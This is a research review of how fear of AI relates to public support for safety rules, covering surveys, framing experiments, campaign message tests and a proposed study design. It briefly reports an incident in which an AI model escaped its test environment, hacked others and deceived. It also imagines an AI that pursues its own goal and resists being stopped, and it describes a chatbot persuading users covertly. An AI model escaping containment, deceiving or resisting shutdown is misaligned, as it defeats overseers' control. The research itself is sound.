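People who feared losing control were much more likely to want stricter rules, but hardly more likely to want rules in the first place. Since 90% of the whole sample wanted legal requirements, fear could not add much. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way is a poor test of what fear goes with. (The question about strictness has its own weakness, because 77% of people had never heard of the EU rules.)

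Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the EU rules. This figure helps rank predictors, but it greatly overstates how well fear predicts an individual's answer. Based on the published probabilities, fear explains only about 9% of the variation in whether people call the rules too weak.

The survey also asked people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, to explain why. Their reasons fell into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse and poor regulation, data and misinformation, and uncertain effects on society. None of the five helped to predict who wanted legal requirements. This is some evidence that particular fears don't lead to particular demands, but it is limited because about 90% of these people wanted requirements, whatever they feared.

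### The aim of the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making people choose between kinds of regulation. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people from online panels in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals, which differed at random in their aim (people's safety or innovation), who wrote them (governments or technology firms) and their level (national or international).

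People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly.

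Perceived risk made less difference to who people thought should write the rules, or at what level. Support for international rules depended less on perceived risk than on whether people thought their country should cooperate with others even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Those who rejected such cooperation had essentially no preference for international AI rules.

Because the features of the proposals were randomized, the experiment shows that a safety aim makes a proposal more popular. Worried people had a stronger preference for proposals with a safety aim, but this is a correlation, since people's fears were not randomized.

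### Fear for one's own job

The best evidence linking a particular fear to particular measures is about jobs. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several studies on automation. Some of them cover technology in general rather than AI.

Kurer and Häusermann (2022) surveyed people in eight European countries. Those who worried that automation would soon replace them were more likely to support longer unemployment benefits, but no more likely to support education and retraining. Busemeyer and Tober (2023) found a similar pattern in 24 countries. Perhaps people who expect to lose their jobs prefer money they can count on to a course that may not lead to a new job. But in a Spanish survey by Bicchi and colleagues (2023), worry about automation went with support for fining firms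 and joining unions, but not for higher benefits or retraining.

In another Spanish survey, of 3,100 adults in 2018, Gallego and colleagues (2022) found that people who worried more about automation were more in favour of slowing technological change. Their actual risk of losing their job to a machine was a poor predictor of their support.

Most of the studies above measured people's worry about their own jobs, so these results may not extend to people who worry about unemployment in general. In a British poll from May 2023, 64% expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 14% were very or fairly worried about its effect on their own job.

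### Matching dangers to measures

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI, run by the University of Queensland in Australia, asks separately about many dangers and several safety measures. In early 2024, people's main worries included cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, unemployment and failures of critical infrastructure. Startup Daily reports that 86% wanted a new government body to regulate AI, and two thirds would support a six-month pause in development.

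These totals don't show whether the people with a particular fear were more likely to support a particular measure. Suppose half of Australians were very worried about AI cyberattacks. If all of the 14% who did not back a regulator were in that half, support would be 72% among the worried and 100% among everyone else. If they were all in the other half, the figures would be reversed, so the same total is compatible with a 28-point gap in either direction. Only individuals' answers, which the survey collected, could show how the fear and the support were related.

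The next table compares the kinds of danger with six measures, plus stricter rules in general. "Evidence" means researchers compared a fear with support for that measure, or something close to it, in the same people. "Plausible" means the measure would be a sensible response to the danger, but none of the studies here tests whether people who fear the danger want the measure.

| Measure | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control | Diffuse social harm | AI risk in general |
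|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | | Plausible | Plausible | | |
| Limits on access | Plausible | | | | |
| Liability for harm | | Plausible | | Evidence, indirect: worry about automation goes with support for fining firms | |
| Licensing body | Plausible | Plausible | | | |
| Pause or ban | | | Plausible | Evidence: worry about one's job goes with support for slowing technology | Evidence: strong link with slowdowns and bans |
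| International treaty | | | Plausible | | Evidence, indirect: little link with preferring international rules |
| Stricter rules in general | | | Evidence: fear of uncontrollable AI goes with finding EU rules too weak | | Evidence: goes with putting safety before innovation |

There is no evidence linking fears of misuse or accidents to support for these measures, even though more Americans worry about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so. The plausible entries are inferred from how the measures work. A licence could keep a powerful model away from criminals, and liability gives a company a reason to fix faults. The entry for testing and diffuse social harm is blank because an image generator that puts illustrators out of work would still pass a test of whether it does its job.

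People do seem to want different measures for different *uses* of AI. In the seven-country experiment, the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. People also preferred that governments rather than firms write the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2023) found something similar in an American survey from 2021, which Dreksler and colleagues summarise. Support for regulating particular uses of AI was mostly just under 50%, well above opposition, but a majority wanted to regulate autonomous weapons. These comparisons are between uses rather than people, so they don't show that those who most fear autonomous weapons are the ones who want a treaty.

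People can fear a specific misuse of facial recognition and still support police use of it. In a Pew Research Center survey from November 2021, 48% of Black Americans and 18% of white Americans expected police to use it disproportionately to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, a gap of 30 points. Yet the two groups differed by only seven points on whether widespread police use would be good for society, with 40% of Black and 47% of white Americans saying it would. Some people may accept the danger because they also want the police to catch criminals, or because they think rules can prevent the abuse.

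### Could trust explain the link?

Trust, as Bullock and colleagues measured it, explains at most a small part of the link between fearing AI and wanting to restrain it. People who distrust AI companies might do both, which would make fear look more important than it is. Perceived risk did correlate at −0.39 with trust in companies and at −0.43 with trust in AI. But holding trust and personal characteristics constant only reduced the link between perceived risk and support from 0.60 to 0.49 for a slowdown, and from 0.64 to 0.59 for bans.

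People who trust AI companies tend to support restrictions less, perhaps largely because they see less to fear. Before perceived risk was added to the regression, trust in the companies had a coefficient of −0.27 for support for a slowdown and −0.11 for support for bans. After it was added, the first fell by about half and the second disappeared.

In the raw data, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05) or bans (−0.01). Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more are more in favour of regulation, but this link appears only when comparing people who trust companies and AI equally. People who trust the government more usually trust companies and AI more too, which cancels out the link.

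The government score also combines trust in governments with the belief that they are able to regulate AI. On the one question that asked only about trust, people with more trust were less supportive of a slowdown (−0.28) and bans (−0.20). With the other scores held constant, the coefficient was positive but only 0.08 for each. Believing that regulation would work may matter more for support than trusting the government.

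Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government or in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. Trust was related to who people wanted to write the rules. People who trusted their government were more in favour of government rules, and those who trusted technology firms were less in favour of them, though even they slightly preferred governments. The lack of a link between trust and support for regulation makes sense if people can want rules without much faith in anyone to make them. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% of US adults trust their country at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, while 47% have little or no trust in it.

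### Could party explain it?

Political views do little to explain support for safety measures in the studies that measured both fear and support. In the American survey from 2023, political orientation had no clear relation to support for a slowdown. Conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans (0.11), but this difference mostly disappeared when the regression included perceived risk (0.04). Left–right ideology didn't predict support for regulation in the seven-country study either. In Germany, 94% of people who intended to vote for left-wing parties wanted legal requirements, as did 88% of those who intended to vote for right-wing parties.

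More recent American polls show larger party differences on some questions. The table combines a figure from ScienceBlog with three YouGov (2026) polls, including one from March on a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development is moving too fast (May) | 77% | 68% | YouGov |
| AI's risks are very serious (September) | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
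| Government has done too little about AI | 77% | 53% | ScienceBlog |
| AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools (March) | 64% | 24% | YouGov |

More than two thirds of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, but only 29% called its risks very serious. Many of those who thought it was moving too fast must therefore have some other reason, or be worried about risks they consider only fairly serious. The gap is widest on the military question. Anthropic wanted to prevent its tools from being used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. A Republican who fears autonomous weapons could still side with a Republican government against a company.

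Party differences in concern can also change quickly, so the weak party effects from 2023 may no longer hold. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%, while the Republican share fell nine points after 2023. The parties ended up about equally concerned but still differed on regulation. Similar levels of concern evidently don't lead to support for similar policies when people disagree about what government should do.

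### Knowledge and a general liking for rules

Knowledge of AI and fear of it seem to be separate reasons for wanting rules. Lundgren and Tallberg tested knowledge with three questions, such as which of several companies works on AI. People who answered all three correctly were more in favour of regulation, but they preferred safety to innovation about as much as others did. Perceived risk still predicted support for regulation when knowledge was held constant, so the link doesn't seem to exist only because people who know more about AI understand both its dangers and the case for rules.

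In the German survey, 40% of people who were very interested in AI had heard of the EU rules, compared with 7% of those with no interest, but interest barely predicted support for legal requirements. Knowledge may also affect how people respond to information. In an experiment that Bullock and colleagues describe, Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

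A simpler explanation is that some people like regulation of any kind. The seven-country study provides a partial check, because its measure of ideology included views on public ownership and government responsibility. People who wanted a bigger role for the state in those areas were no more likely to want AI regulation. None of these studies included questions about rules for food, banks or medicines, which would be a better check.

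Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, could also have affected these results. The American survey allows a rough estimate of it, because it asked people both whether they supported and whether they opposed government regulation that slows AI development. On a scale from 1 to 7, consistent answers to the two questions add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so acquiescence raised each by only about 0.15 points. It could still have strengthened the correlations. All the questions about risk and bans were worded so that agreement meant more fear or more support, while one of the three slowdown questions was reversed. Acquiescence would therefore strengthen the link between risk and support for bans more than the link between risk and support for a slowdown, and the link with bans is indeed stronger.

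### Seven countries, seven ideas of regulation

Support for regulation is high in all seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied, but people want different things from it. The second column shows average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation? | Governments or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
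| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
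| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

China has the highest support for regulation and the weakest preference for safety. This support doesn't seem to come from a belief that AI is out of control. In a 2022 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 74% of people in China thought current safeguards were enough to make AI safe, compared with 80% in India, 30% in Britain and the United States, and 13% in Japan. For many people in China, regulation may mean orderly development under the state.

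The national averages are less reliable than the choices within each country. Chinese participants rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere, which may reflect how they use rating scales. In India, South Africa and Britain, the sample included so few people with little education that the researchers had to count some of them about 16 or 17 times. About 39% of participants failed an attention check, although excluding them made little difference to the results.

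China and the United States, the two AI powers, are the only countries where the public has no clear preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences follow their country's competitive position. If so, the people whose governments matter most for an AI treaty are also the least keen on one, and more fear of AI might not change that.

### Would more fear produce more support?

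None of these studies shows that making people more afraid of AI would make them support more safety measures. Suppose half the people in a town distrust technology companies, and this distrust raises both their fear of AI and their support for a slowdown. Everyone in that half scores 6 on both measures, and everyone in the other half scores 3 on both. Fear and support correlate perfectly, but a frightening documentary could still raise the trusting half's fear to 5 and leave their support at 3.

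In that town, researchers who had measured distrust would find that fear and support were unrelated within each half. In real surveys, researchers can control only for what they asked about, and only as well as their questions measure it. A general dislike of AI is especially hard to control for, because the questions about risk probably measure it in part.

Support could also produce fear. Someone who joins a campaign to ban advanced AI will hear a lot about its dangers and may rate them higher afterwards. The arrows in the German network don't show whether fear leads to support or the reverse, because everyone answered all the questions in a single interview. The probabilities can be read in either direction. Of the people who thought the EU rules were too weak, 60% strongly feared uncontrollable AI, compared with 29% of those who thought the rules were appropriate. Some people in the first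 group may have been afraid because they thought the rules were weak.

In that case, stricter rules might reduce fear. Noetel (2026) reports that nine in ten Australians think safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would increase their trust in AI. The figure comes from the 2025 edition of the Survey Assessing Risks from AI, which had 933 participants, according to UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). People are not always good at predicting how they will feel, but if a government passed such rules, public fear could fall, and demand for further rules could fall with it. A survey taken afterwards might show strict rules alongside little fear, even though fear had helped to bring the rules about.

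Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether their fear or their support changes first. A randomised experiment, in which different groups read about different dangers, would test more directly whether fear changes support.

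## Does describing the danger differently change what people support?

Researchers have run randomised experiments of this kind, but most compare extinction with present-day harms, or bad news about AI with good news. A message can change how concerned people are, which policies they support, or whether they act, and one of these can change without the others. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), research in other fields has found that effects on attitudes do not always match effects on behaviour. Few experiments on AI count real actions, but Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) included signatures on Change.org petitions among the outcomes of an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

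### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The distraction hypothesis is the idea that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

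Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three preregistered experiments, with predictions and methods published in advance. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style.

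The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. Bold figures are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction a few would probably look significant by chance.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
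| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely within ten years (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they increased it. That fits the evidence that people's worries about AI tend to rise and fall together.

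Only the fall of 0.42 points in May favours the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall did not recur in June, but the published p-value for that month implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect could have been anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. This makes a large distraction effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

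People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also thought the two would have about equal impact if they happened, which is surprising because an existential harm could end humanity. In the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, by contrast, American voters rated existential risks as more damaging than economic or ethical ones. Perhaps people in the later study rated both kinds of harm near the top of the scale.

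This evidence is about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that extinction warnings could still affect which problems institutions fund or regulate. Even if voters worry about two problems at once, a parliament may not have time to pass bills on both. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the finding as an example of a general rule. The experiments mostly support that rule for public concern, but they didn't test it for budgets or laws.

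Hoes and Gilardi asked people whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign it, and in May they asked about support for AI governance and policies. But the article reports effects only on ratings of risk. It therefore shows that extinction warnings can raise concern, but not that they increase support for a pause, a regulator or any other policy.

### Beliefs move further than policy support

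*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both beliefs and policy support. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI uses enormous amounts of energy, and two read that it saves energy, for example by making buildings more efficient. Within each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist. A control group read neither message.

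The table combines the scientist's and journalist's versions and gives the change in points compared with the control group. The scales for the environment and regulation run from −100 to +100.

| What people were asked about | After the negative message | After the positive message |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 (could be chance) |
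| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 (could be chance) |
| Subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |

The negative message changed people's view of AI's environmental impact more than five times as much as their support for rules. The small increase in support is also uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. The more common two-sided test would double that to 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

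Opinion on subsidies moved much more after the positive message, perhaps because both that message and the subsidies were about energy use in buildings, while the negative message was about AI in general. If this explanation is right, a message changes support most when it describes the problem a policy addresses. A warning about faulty medical AI might then increase support for testing medical AI but have little effect on support for a licensing body. It made hardly any difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

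Making a danger seem closer may not change policy support either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI that could replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. Taken together, the forecasts made people modestly more worried about unemployment, but support for retraining, a universal basic income and other policies stayed essentially the same.

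Only the most distant date, 2060, clearly increased worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found that date more believable than the others. A date two years away may have sounded like hype in 2024, though it might sound more plausible now.

### Should campaigners talk about extinction or about jobs?

People who want stronger AI rules disagree about which danger to emphasise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for starting with concrete harms. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and write openly as campaigners who want to mobilise the public for rules against catastrophic risks.

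They give three reasons why warnings of extinction might fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They expect messages about jobs, children and relationships to work better, and hope the resulting pressure will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe.

A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random and asked which would make the person most likely to act, and which least likely, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18).

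Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. It ranked last or second-to-last among most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that people considered existential risk less compelling than the other themes, but this does not establish their conclusion that it is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". A message can rank last and still be effective. Suppose 10% of readers would sign a petition without seeing any message, 30% after reading about extinction, and 40% after reading about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message but still triple the number of signatures. Because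 the test had no control group, its results cannot distinguish this case from one in which extinction messages have no effect.

People also had to guess what would make them act, and they may not know. In the Seismic Foundation's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its average a lot. Mental health scored low largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often.

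The ranking also doesn't show why extinction did badly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but did better, so reluctance to think about death cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps people find such weapons more believable because they already exist. People may also respond more to dangers with a human culprit, and weapons usually come up as a form of misuse. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that their three psychological explanations apply to AI.

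A preregistered trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, provides stronger evidence because it randomised what people read. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay that also favours concrete harms, describes the trial. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14.

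Extinction came last again, but jobs did much worse than in the American test. The difference could come from the country, the method or the texts. The American test also had no environmental messages. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the most effective message at 100 and scaled the rest to match. If so, the index shows how the messages compare, but not how many people any of them persuaded.

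Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is an action rather than a stated intention, but the overall figure doesn't show which messages led people to sign. Social Change Lab planned experiments with eight conditions in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people. The margin of error on the difference in signing rates between two groups would then be about six percentage points, so a one-fifth increase in signatures could go undetected.

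The same essay compares a London protest about extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak evidence of which description of AI's dangers works better, because signing a petition takes less effort than going to a protest and people usually object more strongly to a building next door.

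Other campaigners think the public has not heard enough about extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026), Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI argues that most people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risks from AI, and that organisations wrongly behave as if persuading them were the hard part. According to the essay on extinction, a three-person team from ControlAI used this argument to get more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Both sides could be right about their own audience, because an argument that works in a private meeting with a legislator may not bring thousands of people to a town hall.

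Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people worried about extinction raised the alarm before building a broad coalition. But a coalition concerned about jobs might not demand the same rules. People who worry about losing their own job to automation tend to support longer unemployment benefits or slower technological change, and neither would make an AI system safer to operate. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that a campaign about chatbots and children could stop at age limits.

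### Starting with present harms and then adding a catastrophe

A message can also include both kinds of danger. The research company Engagious tested this with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, using dial tests, in which focus group members continuously register their reactions as they listen. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to an alarming recent incident, catastrophic risks and finally specific rules.

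In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it. Many were horrified and now found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

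The incident may well have caused the change, but the test cannot prove it, because Engagious did not randomise the scripts and changed other things between the rounds. In the new script, Engagious acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not accepted about themselves. Focus group members can also influence one another.

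The first round's more important result for policy was that people supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. If most people already want such rules, convincing them that a catastrophe is possible may not add many supporters, though it could make existing supporters care more. Conservatives also responded better to particular measures than to "more regulation", so how the remedy is described may matter as much as how the danger is described.

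The second script reminded people of *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films in which machines turn on humans. Other descriptions can have the opposite effect. The FrameWorks Institute, a communications research group, tested several definitions of AI in *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. A definition might therefore affect whether people see a harmful AI as malicious or as faulty. The test didn't settle whether it would also affect their choice of safety measure.

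### Does the race with China reduce support for rules?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said America should "outrace" China in innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If this argument persuades the public, it could cancel the effect of warnings about AI's dangers.

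An early experiment suggests that such arguments have limited influence. As part of the 2018 survey described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe told every participant that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles:

- an official arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- a warning from Elon Musk that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
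- a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

Participants then answered questions about investing more in military AI and about cooperating with China even if America lost some of its advantage. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The other two articles changed little, although Hawking's contained much the same warning about war. This makes the one positive result less convincing, since it may have been due to Musk himself, the wording or chance.

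The experiment can't isolate the effect of the idea of a race, because the control group had also read about the race. It also included no questions about domestic U.S. safety rules, which Cruz was arguing against.

Recent polls have measured support for those rules directly. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026), the polling company Change Research reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters it surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, and that more Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference in a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that advocates for responsible AI.

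These results show that people still support rules when a question mentions China, but they don't show whether the mention changes how many do. Perhaps 70% would have chosen stricter rules if the question had left China out, compared with the 55% who did when it was included. To find out, a pollster would have to randomly assign half the sample to each version.

Voters also care somewhat about the AI race. A RAND survey found that a majority of Americans see U.S. leadership in AI as crucial, and 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center in June 2026 that being the leader in AI was important. The argument about China may therefore work better on Republicans. In Engagious's focus groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. But most of these men also supported a binding international agreement, so fear of China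 can lead people to support a treaty as well as to oppose national rules.

Reading a vivid story of conflict may even make people think cooperation is more likely. In a small randomised test, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, some participants first read about a threat for which their security advisers recommended an immediate military strike. Of these, 19% expected the United States and China to pause AI development together within a century, compared with 13% of the others. These are forecasts, however, and people who expect a joint pause may not support one.

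### Do the effects last outside a survey?

In most of these experiments, people gave a text their full attention and answered questions right after reading it, whereas in daily life they skim a headline and move on. An experiment on political persuasion by chatbots shows how large the difference can be, although it was not about the dangers of AI.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 1,406 people first had a single, open conversation with a chatbot that argued against their opinion. It moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations toward the position it argued for. If opinions followed a bell curve and a group started evenly split, a shift that size would raise support from 50% to about 64%. In a separate test with 2,566 people, a chatbot tried to persuade its users over eight weeks of ordinary use without telling them. The estimated change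 in how people would vote on the proposal was one percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly three points either way.

The field test's small effect is a good reason to expect news about AI to change opinions less than a survey experiment does. It doesn't mean that the larger effect would have faded, because the covert chatbot had fewer chances to raise the subject and its users had come to it for other reasons. Repetition could also strengthen the effect of news, since a campaign can reach the same people for months.

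Outside a survey, people hear optimistic messages about AI as well as warnings. In the environmental experiment, the negative message raised support for regulation by 5.4 points and the positive one lowered it by 4.2. If the effects simply added up, someone who read both would end up about one point more supportive than before, but this is only a guess because nobody in the experiment read both. Engagious's focus groups also listened to an optimistic script, and they disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. But Engagious was looking for effective messages in favour of safety rules, and the industry might write a better optimistic script.

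Prior exposure could also weaken a message, because people learn little from a warning they have heard many times. This may be why an unfamiliar incident impressed the focus groups more than familiar warnings did. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people answered questions before and after a talk at Harvard about extinction risk. Those who already knew the subject changed their opinions less. But the study had no control group, one of its authors gave the talk, and people who knew the subject may have arrived already convinced.

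In Heinrich and Witko's experiment, the message about jobs worked on people who knew more about technology, perhaps because they could see how the threat might come true. So prior knowledge doesn't always make people harder to influence. Results from early 2024 may not hold at the end of 2026, though, because people in a control group today have already read far more about AI's dangers.

### An experiment that would compare the dangers

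None of these experiments compares how descriptions of misuse, accidents and loss of control affect support for particular safety measures. In the closest, a seven-country study by Lundgren and Tallberg, participants read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare before choosing between kinds of rules. They preferred safety to innovation about equally strongly in all three areas. This could mean that people want safety whatever the danger, but the study compared uses of AI rather than types of danger, and "safety" is too broad to show whether people wanted tests, bans or something else.

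A better experiment would describe the same harm with different causes. Three groups could read about the two-day power cut described earlier, each with a different cause: the extortionist, the software fault or the AI with its own goal. In the third story, the AI would also resist attempts to stop it, so that the danger is clearly a loss of control. A control group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then say how worried they were, choose which of the six safety measures from the previous section they supported, and have the chance to sign a real petition for any of them. The experiment would need several versions of each story, so that the result didn't depend on one striking detail.

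The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups support a measure, each group needs about

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. Here a is 1.96 if researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and b is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To distinguish 50% support from 55%, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

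Three dangers give three pairs of groups to compare, and comparing each pair on six measures makes 18 comparisons. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, researchers could divide that 5% by 18 for each comparison, which raises the critical value a to 2.99.

| What the experiment should detect | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point difference on one measure | 1,560 | 6,200 |
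| A 3-point difference on one measure | 4,350 | 17,400 |
| A 5-point difference in any of 18 comparisons | 2,920 | 11,700 |
| The same after a month, if 30% of people drop out | 4,180 | 16,700 |

The third design would need only slightly more people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments. But expecting a five-percentage-point effect may be optimistic. The environmental message moved support for regulation by 5.4 points on a 200-point scale, which is probably a smaller change than five percent of the population switching sides.

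To find out whether people match remedies to dangers, the researchers would also have to compare support for different measures within each group. For example, the story about the software fault might increase support for testing more than for a pause, and the story about the AI with its own goal might do the reverse. If all three stories increased support for every measure equally, the cause of the danger would matter little for policy, and campaigners could use whichever story people found most believable.

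## How firm is public support, and does it change policy?

Surveys in autumn 2026 found that most Americans wanted to restrain AI. In early October, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%), independents (56%) and people who said they love AI (57%) wanted more. In a random sample of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority.

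None of these questions mentioned a trade-off, and people could rate several priorities highly. About eight in ten also wanted the government to prioritise protecting American workers. The answers show what people approve of, but they don't measure how much people would give up to get it.

### What happens when safety has a price

Support stays high when a question mentions a mild drawback. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. In the poll that Swartz reports, a smaller majority, 55%, supported stricter regulation even if it meant the United States might lose its lead.

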